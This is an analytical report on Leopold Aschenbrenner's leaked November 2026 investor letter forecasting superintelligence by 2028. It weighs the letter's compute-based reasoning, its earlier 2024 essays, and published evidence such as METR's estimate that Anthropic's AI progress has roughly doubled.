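# Leopold Aschenbrenner's November 2026 forecast of AGI by 2027–2028

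## The letter and what it predicts

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a hedge fund manager and former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a letter to his investors dated 24 November 2026, he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He expects about three years' worth of ordinary progress in 2027, a superhuman automated AI researcher by the end of that year, and superintelligence in 2028. His forecast is commonly summarized, less precisely, as "AGI by 2027–2028", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

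*His Wedding Guests Were Arriving* (Jin, Rudegeair and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Aschenbrenner graduated from Columbia University in 2021, aged 19, and worked for the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before joining OpenAI. There he belonged to the superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking sensitive information. According to *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the document was a memo warning that the lab's security could not keep out state hackers. That June he published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page set of essays that extended trends in computing power and algorithms to forecast AGI by 2027. He then founded an investment firm, also called Situational Awareness. Its website says it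 was founded in September 2024, while the filings collected in *Situational Awareness LP* (2026) date the first sale of fund interests to 1 November.

### The leak

The letter, the fund's fifth, runs to 167 pages and covers the third quarter of 2026. Most readers outside the fund first heard of it through news of losses, which The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 November. A stock analyst later posted the full text online, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter circulated among investors from Friday 27 November and reached a much wider public over the weekend, after a summary spread on X. *Ce que disent les experts sur la lettre d’Aschenbrenner fuité* (Nacer, 2026) was covering reactions to the leak by the evening of the 28th. This is why some accounts give the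 28th as the letter's date.

Some of its figures are wrong. Aschenbrenner says Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has more than $200 billion in cash. The site FourWeekMBA checked this against the company's filings and found $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reports in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026). The error has no bearing on how fast AI is improving, but it is a reason to check the letter's numbers against other published sources where they exist.

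### What Aschenbrenner stands to gain

The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, much of it with borrowed money, and then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter. It was still up 88.5% for the year through September, because $100 that grows by 439% becomes $539, and a 65% loss then leaves about $189.

Anthropic is the fund's largest private investment. 虎嗅网 puts the stake at roughly $5 billion, about three times the $1.58 billion in holdings disclosed in the fund's quarterly stock filing for the end of September. The fund first bought in early 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at around $60 billion, according to 晓静's article for Tencent's technology desk, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). Aschenbrenner is married to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Varun, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2026).

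So he profits if other people come to believe that Anthropic's models will soon do Anthropic's research. He has also just lost most of his clients' money in one quarter, which gives him an obvious reason to describe a very large reward for those who stay. But he published a similar timeline in June 2024, before he had a fund or a stake to defend, so the money cannot be the source of his belief. It may still affect which numbers he picks and how he presents them. That risk is greatest for figures about Anthropic, which include many of the letter's central ones.

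### The dated predictions

凤凰网 gives the fullest list of dates, and the other detailed accounts agree with it where they overlap.

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | Claude fully automates half of Anthropic's research and development | 凤凰网, Faisal |
| November 2027 | The automated share reaches 95% | 凤凰网, Faisal |
| End of 2027 | A superhuman automated AI researcher exists | 凤凰网, 晓静 |
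| 2028 | "Full-on superintelligence" | Dina, 凤凰网 |

The dates for 2027 depend on how fast AI progresses. The fund's internal model yields between two and six years of progress during 2027, with a median of about three. A "year of progress" is the amount of improvement in a normal recent year, before AI sped up research. Aschenbrenner also expects robotics to have its "ChatGPT moment" late in 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass $1 trillion in run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by that December. Nearly all the predictions on the list can therefore be checked within about thirteen months of the letter, which is unusual for a forecast of this kind. He writes that in a year either the fund or the market will look very embarrassed.

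He is more confident in some of these predictions than in others. According to 凤凰网, he cautions that the curve behind the June and November dates is a hypothesis and not a fit, meaning that he did not derive its shape from data points. The forecast depends heavily on that shape, because the share of the work that still needs people would fall tenfold between June and November, from a half to a twentieth.

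Reports differ on how firmly Aschenbrenner predicts superintelligence in 2028. Dina reports that he told investors it will arrive that year, but adds that The Next Web had not reviewed the letter. Faisal writes that Aschenbrenner considers it plausible and stresses that the timing is highly uncertain. 晓静, who covers the argument in more detail than either, also reports it as something that may happen. These reports need not conflict, since Aschenbrenner could have used a phrase like "full-on superintelligence in 2028" on one page and hedged it on another. It is safer to attribute the hedged version to him.

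### Whether the letter dates AGI

None of these four accounts reports a date for AGI in the letter. "AGI by 2027–2028" appears to be other people's summary, and it probably combines claims from two documents. AGI in 2027 was the headline claim of the 2024 essays. 虎嗅网, which goes through both texts, traces the AGI dates to the essays, including a prediction that the US government would start its own AGI project in 2027 or 2028. The letter adds a date of 2028 for superintelligence, which is a much stronger claim than AGI by that year.

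The term "AGI" had also become ambiguous by late 2026. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the AGI threshold, which it defines as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Others thought the announcement hasty. If OpenAI's claim is accepted, "AGI by 2027" had already come true two months before Aschenbrenner sent the letter, though anyone who reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work can still regard the question as open.

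Even the 2024 essays used more than one standard for AGI. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest, describes AGI as the point where AI can completely automate remote jobs. The essays also describe it as a system that could do all the work of Aschenbrenner and his friends, and Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes the line that it is "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. AI research is only one of thousands of remote occupations, and it is the one that AI companies know best and have most reason to automate.

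In this report, an automated AI researcher is a system that can do the whole job of a researcher at a leading AI company. It has to pick a promising question, write the code, run the experiment, judge whether the result is real and decide what to try next. It doesn't have to be able to defend a client in court or manage a hospital ward, so it could exist before AGI does. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in essentially every field, including law and medicine. AGI would only match capable people, but in all or nearly all of the same fields.

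Aschenbrenner's forecast goes from an automated AI researcher to superintelligence without treating AGI as a separate milestone. The automated researcher matters to him because it would build the more capable systems that follow. *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and their co-authors, follows the same sequence. In it, AI first automates most of one company's research, then becomes a superhuman AI researcher, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027.

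Because the milestones are separate, the forecast can come partly true. Claude could do 95% of Anthropic's research tasks while people still make the few decisions that determine whether the rest is worth doing. In that case, the November prediction would be right and the December one wrong. An automated researcher could also arrive on time but take many years to produce anything that outclasses human experts in fields where experiments are slow.

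### How the forecast measures progress

In the letter, Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used for AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For example, if a company trains a model on 10,000 chips one year and 30,000 of the same chips the next, and its researchers find methods that get three times as much out of each chip, its effective compute grows ninefold. He estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year in recent years, with chips and algorithms each contributing a factor of roughly three.

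Forecasters who work with factors like these usually count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, because 3.2 times 3.2 is roughly 10. OOMs are convenient because you can add them instead of multiplying factors. For example, half an OOM a year from chips plus half an OOM a year from algorithms makes one OOM a year, which over three years is three OOMs, or a factor of 1,000.

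Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods that yields the same capability from less computing power. If methods improve threefold in a year, a model that took 9,000 chips to train last year takes 3,000 now, over the same number of days. This half of the sum matters most to the forecast because it depends on research, which AI has started to take over, while adding chips requires factories, power stations and time.

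The split between chips and algorithms also explains why a large speed-up in research produces a smaller one overall. 晓静 reports that Aschenbrenner estimates algorithmic progress is now two to three times as fast as before, and AI progress as a whole 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Counting in OOMs gives the same figures. Chips and algorithms used to add half an OOM a year each, for a total of one. If chips still add half an OOM and algorithms now add 1 to 1.5, the total is 1.5 to 2 OOMs a year.

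Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. In an invented example, researchers without AI take twelve months to make a threefold gain in algorithms. With today's models they work twice as fast and need six. The improved models let them work three times as fast, so the next threefold gain takes four months, and at four times the original speed the one after that takes three. The three gains take thirteen months in total, instead of the three years they would take without AI.

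The loop can exist without accelerating, however. Suppose researchers find the easy ideas first, and each threefold gain takes twice as much research as the one before. With the same help from AI, the three gains now take six, eight and twelve months. AI still helps a great deal, since unaided researchers would have needed seven years, but each gain takes longer than the last. The main question for Aschenbrenner and his critics is whether the real process looks like the first case or the second.

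People also mean different things when they say that RSI has begun. Der Spiegel (2026) describes RSI as a future in which AI systems set their own goals and optimize themselves. It reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic considered such systems not yet achieved, though they "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Aschenbrenner makes a weaker claim about the present, which is compatible with Anthropic's view. He says that models already write training code, help look for better algorithms and analyze experiments, while people still direct the work. In his account, the feedback loop works only through algorithms for now, and AI-designed chips and robot-built data centers begin to loosen the limits on hardware only from 2028.

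## How the June 2024 essays reached AGI by 2027

In 2019, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could barely write a few sensible sentences. Four years later, GPT-4 was acing high-school exams. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) estimated how much extra computing power and algorithmic progress had gone into that change, and argued that the next four years would add roughly the same amount again. He reasoned that a second jump of that size could produce AI able to do the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. He called the method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) and wrote that accepting the result required only "believing in straight lines on a graph", not science fiction.

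### The count

For computing power, Aschenbrenner used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ calculations, and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. Aschenbrenner put the growth at 3,000- to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). This was faster than normal because OpenAI went from something like a small experiment with GPT-2 to filling a data center with GPT-3. Over the previous 15 years, training compute for leading models had grown by about half an OOM a year, mostly because companies kept spending more.

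The evidence on algorithms is thinner. The best of it comes from image recognition, where researchers published their methods. From 2012 to 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given score on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by about half an OOM a year. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. Because the leading labs had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, Aschenbrenner also looks at prices for recent years. The cost of getting about half the answers right on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, fell almost 1,000-fold in under two years. He concedes that this is the cost of running a model, not training one, and that the two need not fall together.

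His totals for the two periods, in OOMs, are:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023 | After GPT-4, 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess 5 |

Five OOMs is a 100,000-fold increase. If OpenAI needed three months to train GPT-4, a lab with 100,000 times the effective compute could train it again in about a minute.

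At a combined one OOM a year, the trend lines alone give four OOMs by the end of 2027, one short of five. His best guess for algorithms matches the trend, so the fifth has to come from computing power. That would require a company to build a training cluster costing $100 billion or more by the end of 2027, which he called "plausible", while he thought a cluster in the tens of billions very likely. Four OOMs would also be less than his lowest estimate for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. His prediction of a second jump as large as the first therefore depends on investment growing faster than its long-run trend, as well as on extrapolating trend lines.

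### Turning a chatbot into a worker

The count covers only the underlying model's capability. Aschenbrenner adds "unhobbling," his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. Early chatbots had to answer hard math problems without working through them first. Prompting them to write out their steps, a technique called chain of thought, could improve their results on math and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in effective compute. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measured a similar effect on tasks where a model has to act on its own. The raw GPT-4 model completed 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released completed 20%. More training, better tools and supporting software raised the figure to nearly 40%.

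Aschenbrenner thought models in 2024 still had three limitations. They lacked information about the company they were working for, like a clever new employee five minutes after arriving. They also could not use a computer the way a person does or work on anything for long.

He puts numbers on the last of these. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, the few hundred tokens over which GPT-4 could think coherently correspond to a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens would correspond to months. He suggests that these four extra OOMs of thinking on each problem might be equivalent to as much as three OOMs of extra training, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The ratio comes from a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking time made up for one OOM less training. A board game with fixed rules and a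 clear winner is weak evidence about months of research, and he offers the conversion only as a possibility.

Aschenbrenner could not measure unhobbling as a whole on the same scale as chips and algorithms, so the five OOMs include none of it. Yet he relies on it for the most important change he expects, from a chatbot to a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a company, reads its documents and spends weeks finishing a project on its own. His forecast about jobs therefore has no trend line comparable to the one behind his forecast of better models, which is the part that looks most precise.

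### The second jump and the meaning of AGI

Aschenbrenner compared models with schoolchildren to explain what five more OOMs would achieve. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. On this scale, four years of AI progress equaled about twelve years of a child's development. Another twelve years would take an 18-year-old to 30, an age at which many people have a doctorate and a research job. He therefore expected models in 2027 to outperform people with PhDs and probably the best experts in a field.

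Aschenbrenner complained that people were watering down "AGI" to mean a really good chatbot. By his own standards, AGI had to be able to do an AI researcher's job or nearly any remote job, but his argument depends only on the research job. Once AI could do AI research, he expected the automated researchers to remove the remaining obstacles to automating everything else. He allowed that robotics might take longer and that regulation could delay the use of AI in medicine and law.

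Aschenbrenner words his forecast more confidently in some places than in others. He opens the chapter by calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and later says the world is "on course" for it, but a few lines after that he warns that the error bars are large and that progress could stall. He gives no probability for 2027 in the chapter. In the introduction, he writes without hedging that by the end of the decade "we will have superintelligence". Axios cautioned readers at the time that the essay "relies on lots of speculation and projection".

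In an addendum, Aschenbrenner places the single most likely year for AGI "later this decade or so". His reasoning there is better than his slogan about straight lines. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so he thinks the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute instead of years. He expected about ten OOMs of growth in the 2020s and far slower growth from the early 2030s, because by then companies would be near the limit of what they could spend on a cluster, chip designers would have already specialized their chips for AI, and most of the scientific talent that could move into AI would have moved. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come during the rapid growth. Otherwise, it might be a long way off. This argument supports a decade and not a particular year, so someone can accept it and still think 2027 is too early.

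### From automated researchers to superintelligence

The second chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts from the point where an AI system can do an AI researcher's entire job. A company could then run as many copies of that system as its chips allowed, which Aschenbrenner estimates at about 100 million.

Aschenbrenner's estimate starts with the number of chips he expected in 2027, which was tens of millions when measured in A100s, an Nvidia chip that rented for about $1 an hour. At OpenAI's 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so 30 million chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips could do the thinking of more than 160 million people. Aschenbrenner rounds this up to 200 million and then sets half the chips aside for experiments. He says the exact figure hardly matters, which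 is fair, because the leading labs then had only a few hundred researchers each and his argument would hold even if the figure were off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

A lab could also run fewer copies at higher speed. He calculated that it could run about a million at 100 times human speed, each doing a year's work in a few days. He expected the copies to have read every paper in the field, to learn from one another's experiments, and to need training only once, since the lab could copy the result.

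This would give a lab perhaps a million times as much research labor, but Aschenbrenner assumes it would speed up progress only tenfold. Algorithms normally improve by half an OOM a year, so at ten times that rate they would improve by five OOMs, a decade's worth of progress, in one year. That is about the size of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but it would start from systems already as good as expert researchers. He concludes that going from AGI to superintelligence in about a year is "strikingly plausible", the same phrase he used for AGI by 2027.

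### The bottlenecks he considered

Aschenbrenner thought the most important obstacle was a shortage of computing power for experiments, because a million extra researchers would have to test their ideas on the same chips. He argued that they would use the chips at least ten times as effectively. They could test ideas on small models first, as human researchers do, and by 2027 a model as large as GPT-4 would count as small. Colleagues at AI labs also told him that avoiding bugs and skipping uninformative experiments would cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. Every gain in efficiency would free chips for more experiments.

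His friend James Bradbury made a version of the opposing case that Aschenbrenner found especially compelling. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of computing power. If so, adding researchers without adding chips would achieve little. Aschenbrenner answers that few strong academics worked on language models, that those who did lacked the labs' unpublished know-how, and that no academic can read every paper or work at 100 times human speed. These reasonable points explain the academics' record, but they don't show how much extra researchers can do when chips are scarce, so the tenfold figure remains a judgment. Forethought's later *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also found a good chance that computing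 power would slow the process only in its late stages.

Another obstacle is the part of the job that AI can't yet do. If AI takes over 70% of a researcher's work, the other 30% soon limits the whole. Aschenbrenner agrees with the economists who make this argument about the wider economy, but he needs AI to automate just one occupation. He expected the last stretch to take a couple of years at most, and he sketched a slower schedule to allow for it:

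- In 2026–27, AI engineers with blind spots speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times.
- In 2027–28, AI can do more than 90% of the research, and progress is at least three times as fast.
- In 2028–29, progress reaches ten times its old speed and leads to superintelligence.

This fallback is closer to the timetable in his 2026 letter than his main version is.

He also thought five more OOMs of better algorithms were probably physically possible. The field had gained about five OOMs in the previous decade with fairly simple ideas, and people learn from far less data than AI models do. There must be a limit, since an improvement of 25 OOMs would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten calculations.

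The remaining objection is diminishing returns. As the easy ideas run out, the automated researchers might only keep progress at its old pace. Aschenbrenner agrees that ideas will get harder to find, but he thinks a lab would have far more researchers than it needed to make up for this. It might need thousands to keep up the pace for another four years, and it would have the equivalent of 100 million.

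It is harder to say whether progress could keep accelerating after the first burst. Aschenbrenner thinks this depends on whether each tenfold improvement in algorithms takes more or less than ten times the effort of the last. On the trend, algorithms improve 100-fold in four years, and he guesses that a leading lab's research staff had grown only about tenfold over such a period. If so, a 100-fold improvement would let a lab run 100 times as many automated researchers on the same chips, while the next 100-fold improvement would need only ten times as many, so progress would keep accelerating.

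This calculation leaves out computing power, which by his own trend also grew about 100-fold in those four years. He had just argued that algorithmic progress needs both researchers and experiments. If the extra chips produced some of the gains, then ten times the staff would not have been enough without them, and the automated researchers would not have a similar increase in computing power. By attributing all the gains to people, he makes a self-sustaining process look more likely than the figures warrant. He also argues that the process needn't sustain itself forever, since a one-off, million-fold increase in research labor could bring several OOMs of progress before diminishing returns set in.

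He thought these obstacles together ruled out an overnight explosion. He still mainly expected vastly superhuman AI to follow full automation within a year, or a few years at most.

### What critics said in 2024

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the newsletter AI Snake Oil, objected to inferring new abilities from growth in effective compute. Research on scaling shows that bigger models trained on more data get steadily better at predicting the next word. But users care about what a model can do, and no comparable law predicts which new abilities will appear or when. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that anyone can tell from a trend when it will end. Processor clock speeds and airplane speeds both rose for decades and then stopped, partly because companies no longer found further increases worth paying for. They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone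 will lead to AGI", and they accused Aschenbrenner of confusing test scores with real-world usefulness.

Aschenbrenner had anticipated the objection that scaling predicts only next-word accuracy. In a footnote he calls this a misconception and points out that GPT-4's coding performance fitted a consistent trend over six orders of magnitude of computing power. This is a good reply about test performance, but it doesn't settle whether a model that writes correct short programs can run a research project for three months. He didn't claim that scaling alone would be enough for that either, and relied on unhobbling to make up the difference. The disagreement is about whether the remaining obstacles between a high-scoring model and a competent colleague are easy or hard to fix.

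Trent Kannegieter thought the models' limitations were deep. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the essays' comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. Teenagers can learn to drive, and they rarely invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 got fewer than one in ten arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems, the best AI score in July 2024 was 43%, against a human average of 84%. Kannegieter also noted that "hallucination", the usual term for a model's confident fabrications, appears only once in the essays' 165 pages. An automated researcher that built new work on its own fabrications would soon be useless.

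Aschenbrenner had already called the school comparison "highly imperfect" and GPT-4 uneven. He put most of its failures down to hobbling, and thought a little more training might teach models to notice and correct their own mistakes. This explanation is hard to test, because it can excuse almost any failure until someone fixes it or gives up. But Kannegieter went further and wrote that language models can't reason at all, a claim that is now out of date. According to a summary of his 2026 letter by 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), Aschenbrenner credits a group of about 10,000 OpenAI agents with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kannegieter was right that the school comparison was loose, but that didn't mean progress was about to stop.

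Of the objections to his forecast, Aschenbrenner worried most that the labs could run out of data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Training on the same text again helps for a while, but the benefit is almost gone after about 16 passes. He wrote that without a new approach the labs would "plateau" despite all their spending, and that there was "a very real chance" of this.

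Aschenbrenner expected labs to overcome the shortage of training data by getting models to learn more from each text. A model in training skims a math textbook once at great speed, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks, tries some exercises, gets them wrong and tries again. Labs were working on ways for models to practice like this. He cited as a precedent the Go program AlphaGo, which first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He also cited the optimism of people in the industry, including Amodei, who guessed that data would not be a blocker.

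Kannegieter called this faith that researchers would find a solution. Analysts expected high-quality public text to run out around 2028, copyright lawsuits might make some of it unavailable sooner, and much of what experts know has never been written down. Every game of Go has a winner and a loser, but most real work provides no such clear signal to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in AI Snake Oil and predicted that large gains from self-play would be the exception outside games, though they allowed that writing code might be one of the exceptions. That concession is important for Aschenbrenner's argument because he needs AI to master AI research before anything else, and much of that work consists of writing code, running it and seeing whether the result improves.

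## The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

In 2024, Aschenbrenner could only guess how much AI would help the people who build it. By November 2026 the leading labs were publishing figures on this, and he cites many of them in his letter. Most measure activity, such as how long AI agents run and how much code engineers add. But a lab can become far busier without its models improving any faster, so his claim that AI progress is now 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before depends mainly on a different figure, METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving.

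### Agents, tokens and computing power

An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a code editor. The letter gives these figures for the two labs, most of which 晓静 also reports:

| Lab | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Agent-hours per researcher-hour | From 0.2 in February 2026 to 19 by the end of August |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | More than 45 times the 2024 level |
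| Anthropic | Share of computing power that goes to internal use of Claude | About 15% in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Agent-days per human workday | From 0.7 in May 2025 to about 8 |
| OpenAI | Code output | 5.1 times its earlier level |

A ratio of 19 agent-hours per researcher-hour comes to 152 agent-hours over an eight-hour working day. About six agents could supply that by running around the clock, so each researcher isn't necessarily supervising 19 at once. OpenAI's ratio of 8 would require fewer than three agents. An agent-hour also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's time. An agent might finish a researcher's day of work in ten minutes, or spend six hours chasing a bug that it created. The ratio rises both when agents become more useful and when staff get into the habit of leaving them on.

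Going from 0.2 to 19 in a little over six months means doubling about once a month. The letter also says that lab employees' token use doubles about every month. Both figures describe the same growth, so they should count as one piece of evidence.

The starting date for OpenAI's ratio, May 2025, is probably wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents' total running time was still below that of human labor before June 2026, and that it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday by mid-August. OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent, only in April 2025. A ratio of 0.7 in May 2025 would mean that agents almost caught up with people within weeks and then took another year to pass them. A ratio of 0.7 in May 2026 fits the other numbers much better. If the year is a typo, the ratio rose to 8 in about six months instead of eighteen, which is faster than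 the letter suggests.

Token use is also a poor measure of how much work people get done. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role, who is unlikely to have done 13 times as much legal work.

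Anthropic could have sold the computing power behind the 15% share to customers or used it to train models, so its managers evidently think their staff's agents are a better use of it. They might be right, but the share measures the computing power used for research, not the progress that results. The figure also covers only one month, so it can't show a trend.

OpenAI reports its internal use in dollars, at the prices outside developers pay. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. These amounts overstate what OpenAI pays. According to 晓静, the letter puts Anthropic's gross margin on running its models for customers at 86%. If OpenAI's margin were the same, $23,000 of use would cost it about $3,200.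 The list price is a better measure of the cost if computing power is so scarce that OpenAI would otherwise have sold it, because OpenAI then gives up the full amount. Neither figure measures the value of the research, because researchers get the tokens free and have much less reason than a paying customer to stop when the results aren't worth the price.

### Code and experiments

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It cautioned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR staff argued in a note that the eightfold figure made it plausible that AI had more than doubled what researchers could do, a much smaller effect.

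The letter's 45-fold figure implies that code per engineer then grew more than fivefold again within months. Anthropic's warning applies even more strongly to this larger number. When code takes almost no effort to write, people ask for code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool to draw a single chart, or five versions of a program when they will keep only one.

OpenAI's code output rose only 5.1-fold, about a ninth as much, and the gap is unexplained. Part of it may come from the starting point. Anthropic compares itself with 2024, before agents could do much, and a company that starts counting later misses some of the growth. The measures also differ, since Anthropic counts code merged per engineer, while OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, counts lines of code changed. OpenAI also defines researchers broadly, including people who manage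 projects. OpenAI's own figure varies with the chart and the period. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, read the November data as an increase of about eightfold.

Anthropic's staff may also use agents more. But the ratios of 19 and 8 differ by a factor of only 2.4, which would explain a small part of a ninefold gap. Grendel1209 thinks the two companies' models are close in ability. If so, the amount of code a lab writes is a poor guide to how quickly its models improve.

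Experiments measure progress more directly than code does, because researchers have to test an idea before they can use it, but the number of experiments has grown far less. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner concedes that researchers who write 50 times as much code may run only about twice as many experiments. Experiments need scarce chips, and some of the work still needs human judgment. OpenAI said in September that the number of experiments per active experimenter had reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but added that its computing power had also grown significantly. By November, according to Grendel1209, experiments per researcher had almost leveled off, even though researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July.

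Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a twofold speed-up at Anthropic, because OpenAI has comparable models, uses them very heavily and should see a similar effect. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that better research means more experiments. Researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, make fewer mistakes or run larger experiments, none of which would raise the count. Aschenbrenner expected such gains in 2024, when he argued that automated researchers would get more out of the same chips. The flat count does weaken the simplest account, in which AI speeds up research by letting people try many more ideas.

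OpenAI also measures how often its agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They did best at monitoring training runs (79%) and worst at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%).

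These rates describe research work better than lines of code do, and they are rising fast, but people still have a lot to do. OpenAI said in its September report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, because the parts of the job that are hardest to automate would increasingly hold up the rest.

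Anthropic has published results of its own that look more dramatic. In one internal test, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, while the unreleased Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast in April 2026. This engineering work matters to a lab, but it is close to an ideal task for AI because the goal is clear and speed is easy to measure. Tom's Hardware noted that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures, and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

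### METR's estimate

METR tried to measure progress directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, less than three weeks before Aschenbrenner's letter. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

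Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, though it didn't ask to test those models itself and wasn't given the chance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. METR added that it would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

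The published part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. If they had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a 1.9-fold speed-up would mean 19 points a year. Its estimates, together with an earlier one that Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites from Anthropic, are:

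| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration.

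METR offered two explanations for why the result for all developers (1.4) is lower than Anthropic's (1.9). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 the less reliable number. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also inflate its speed-up, because the later pace is compared with the earlier one.

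On the other hand, the unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. With them included, scores kept rising quickly after the large jump that came with Claude Mythos. METR placed each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made that one jump and then returned to its usual pace.

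### How much of the speed-up AI caused

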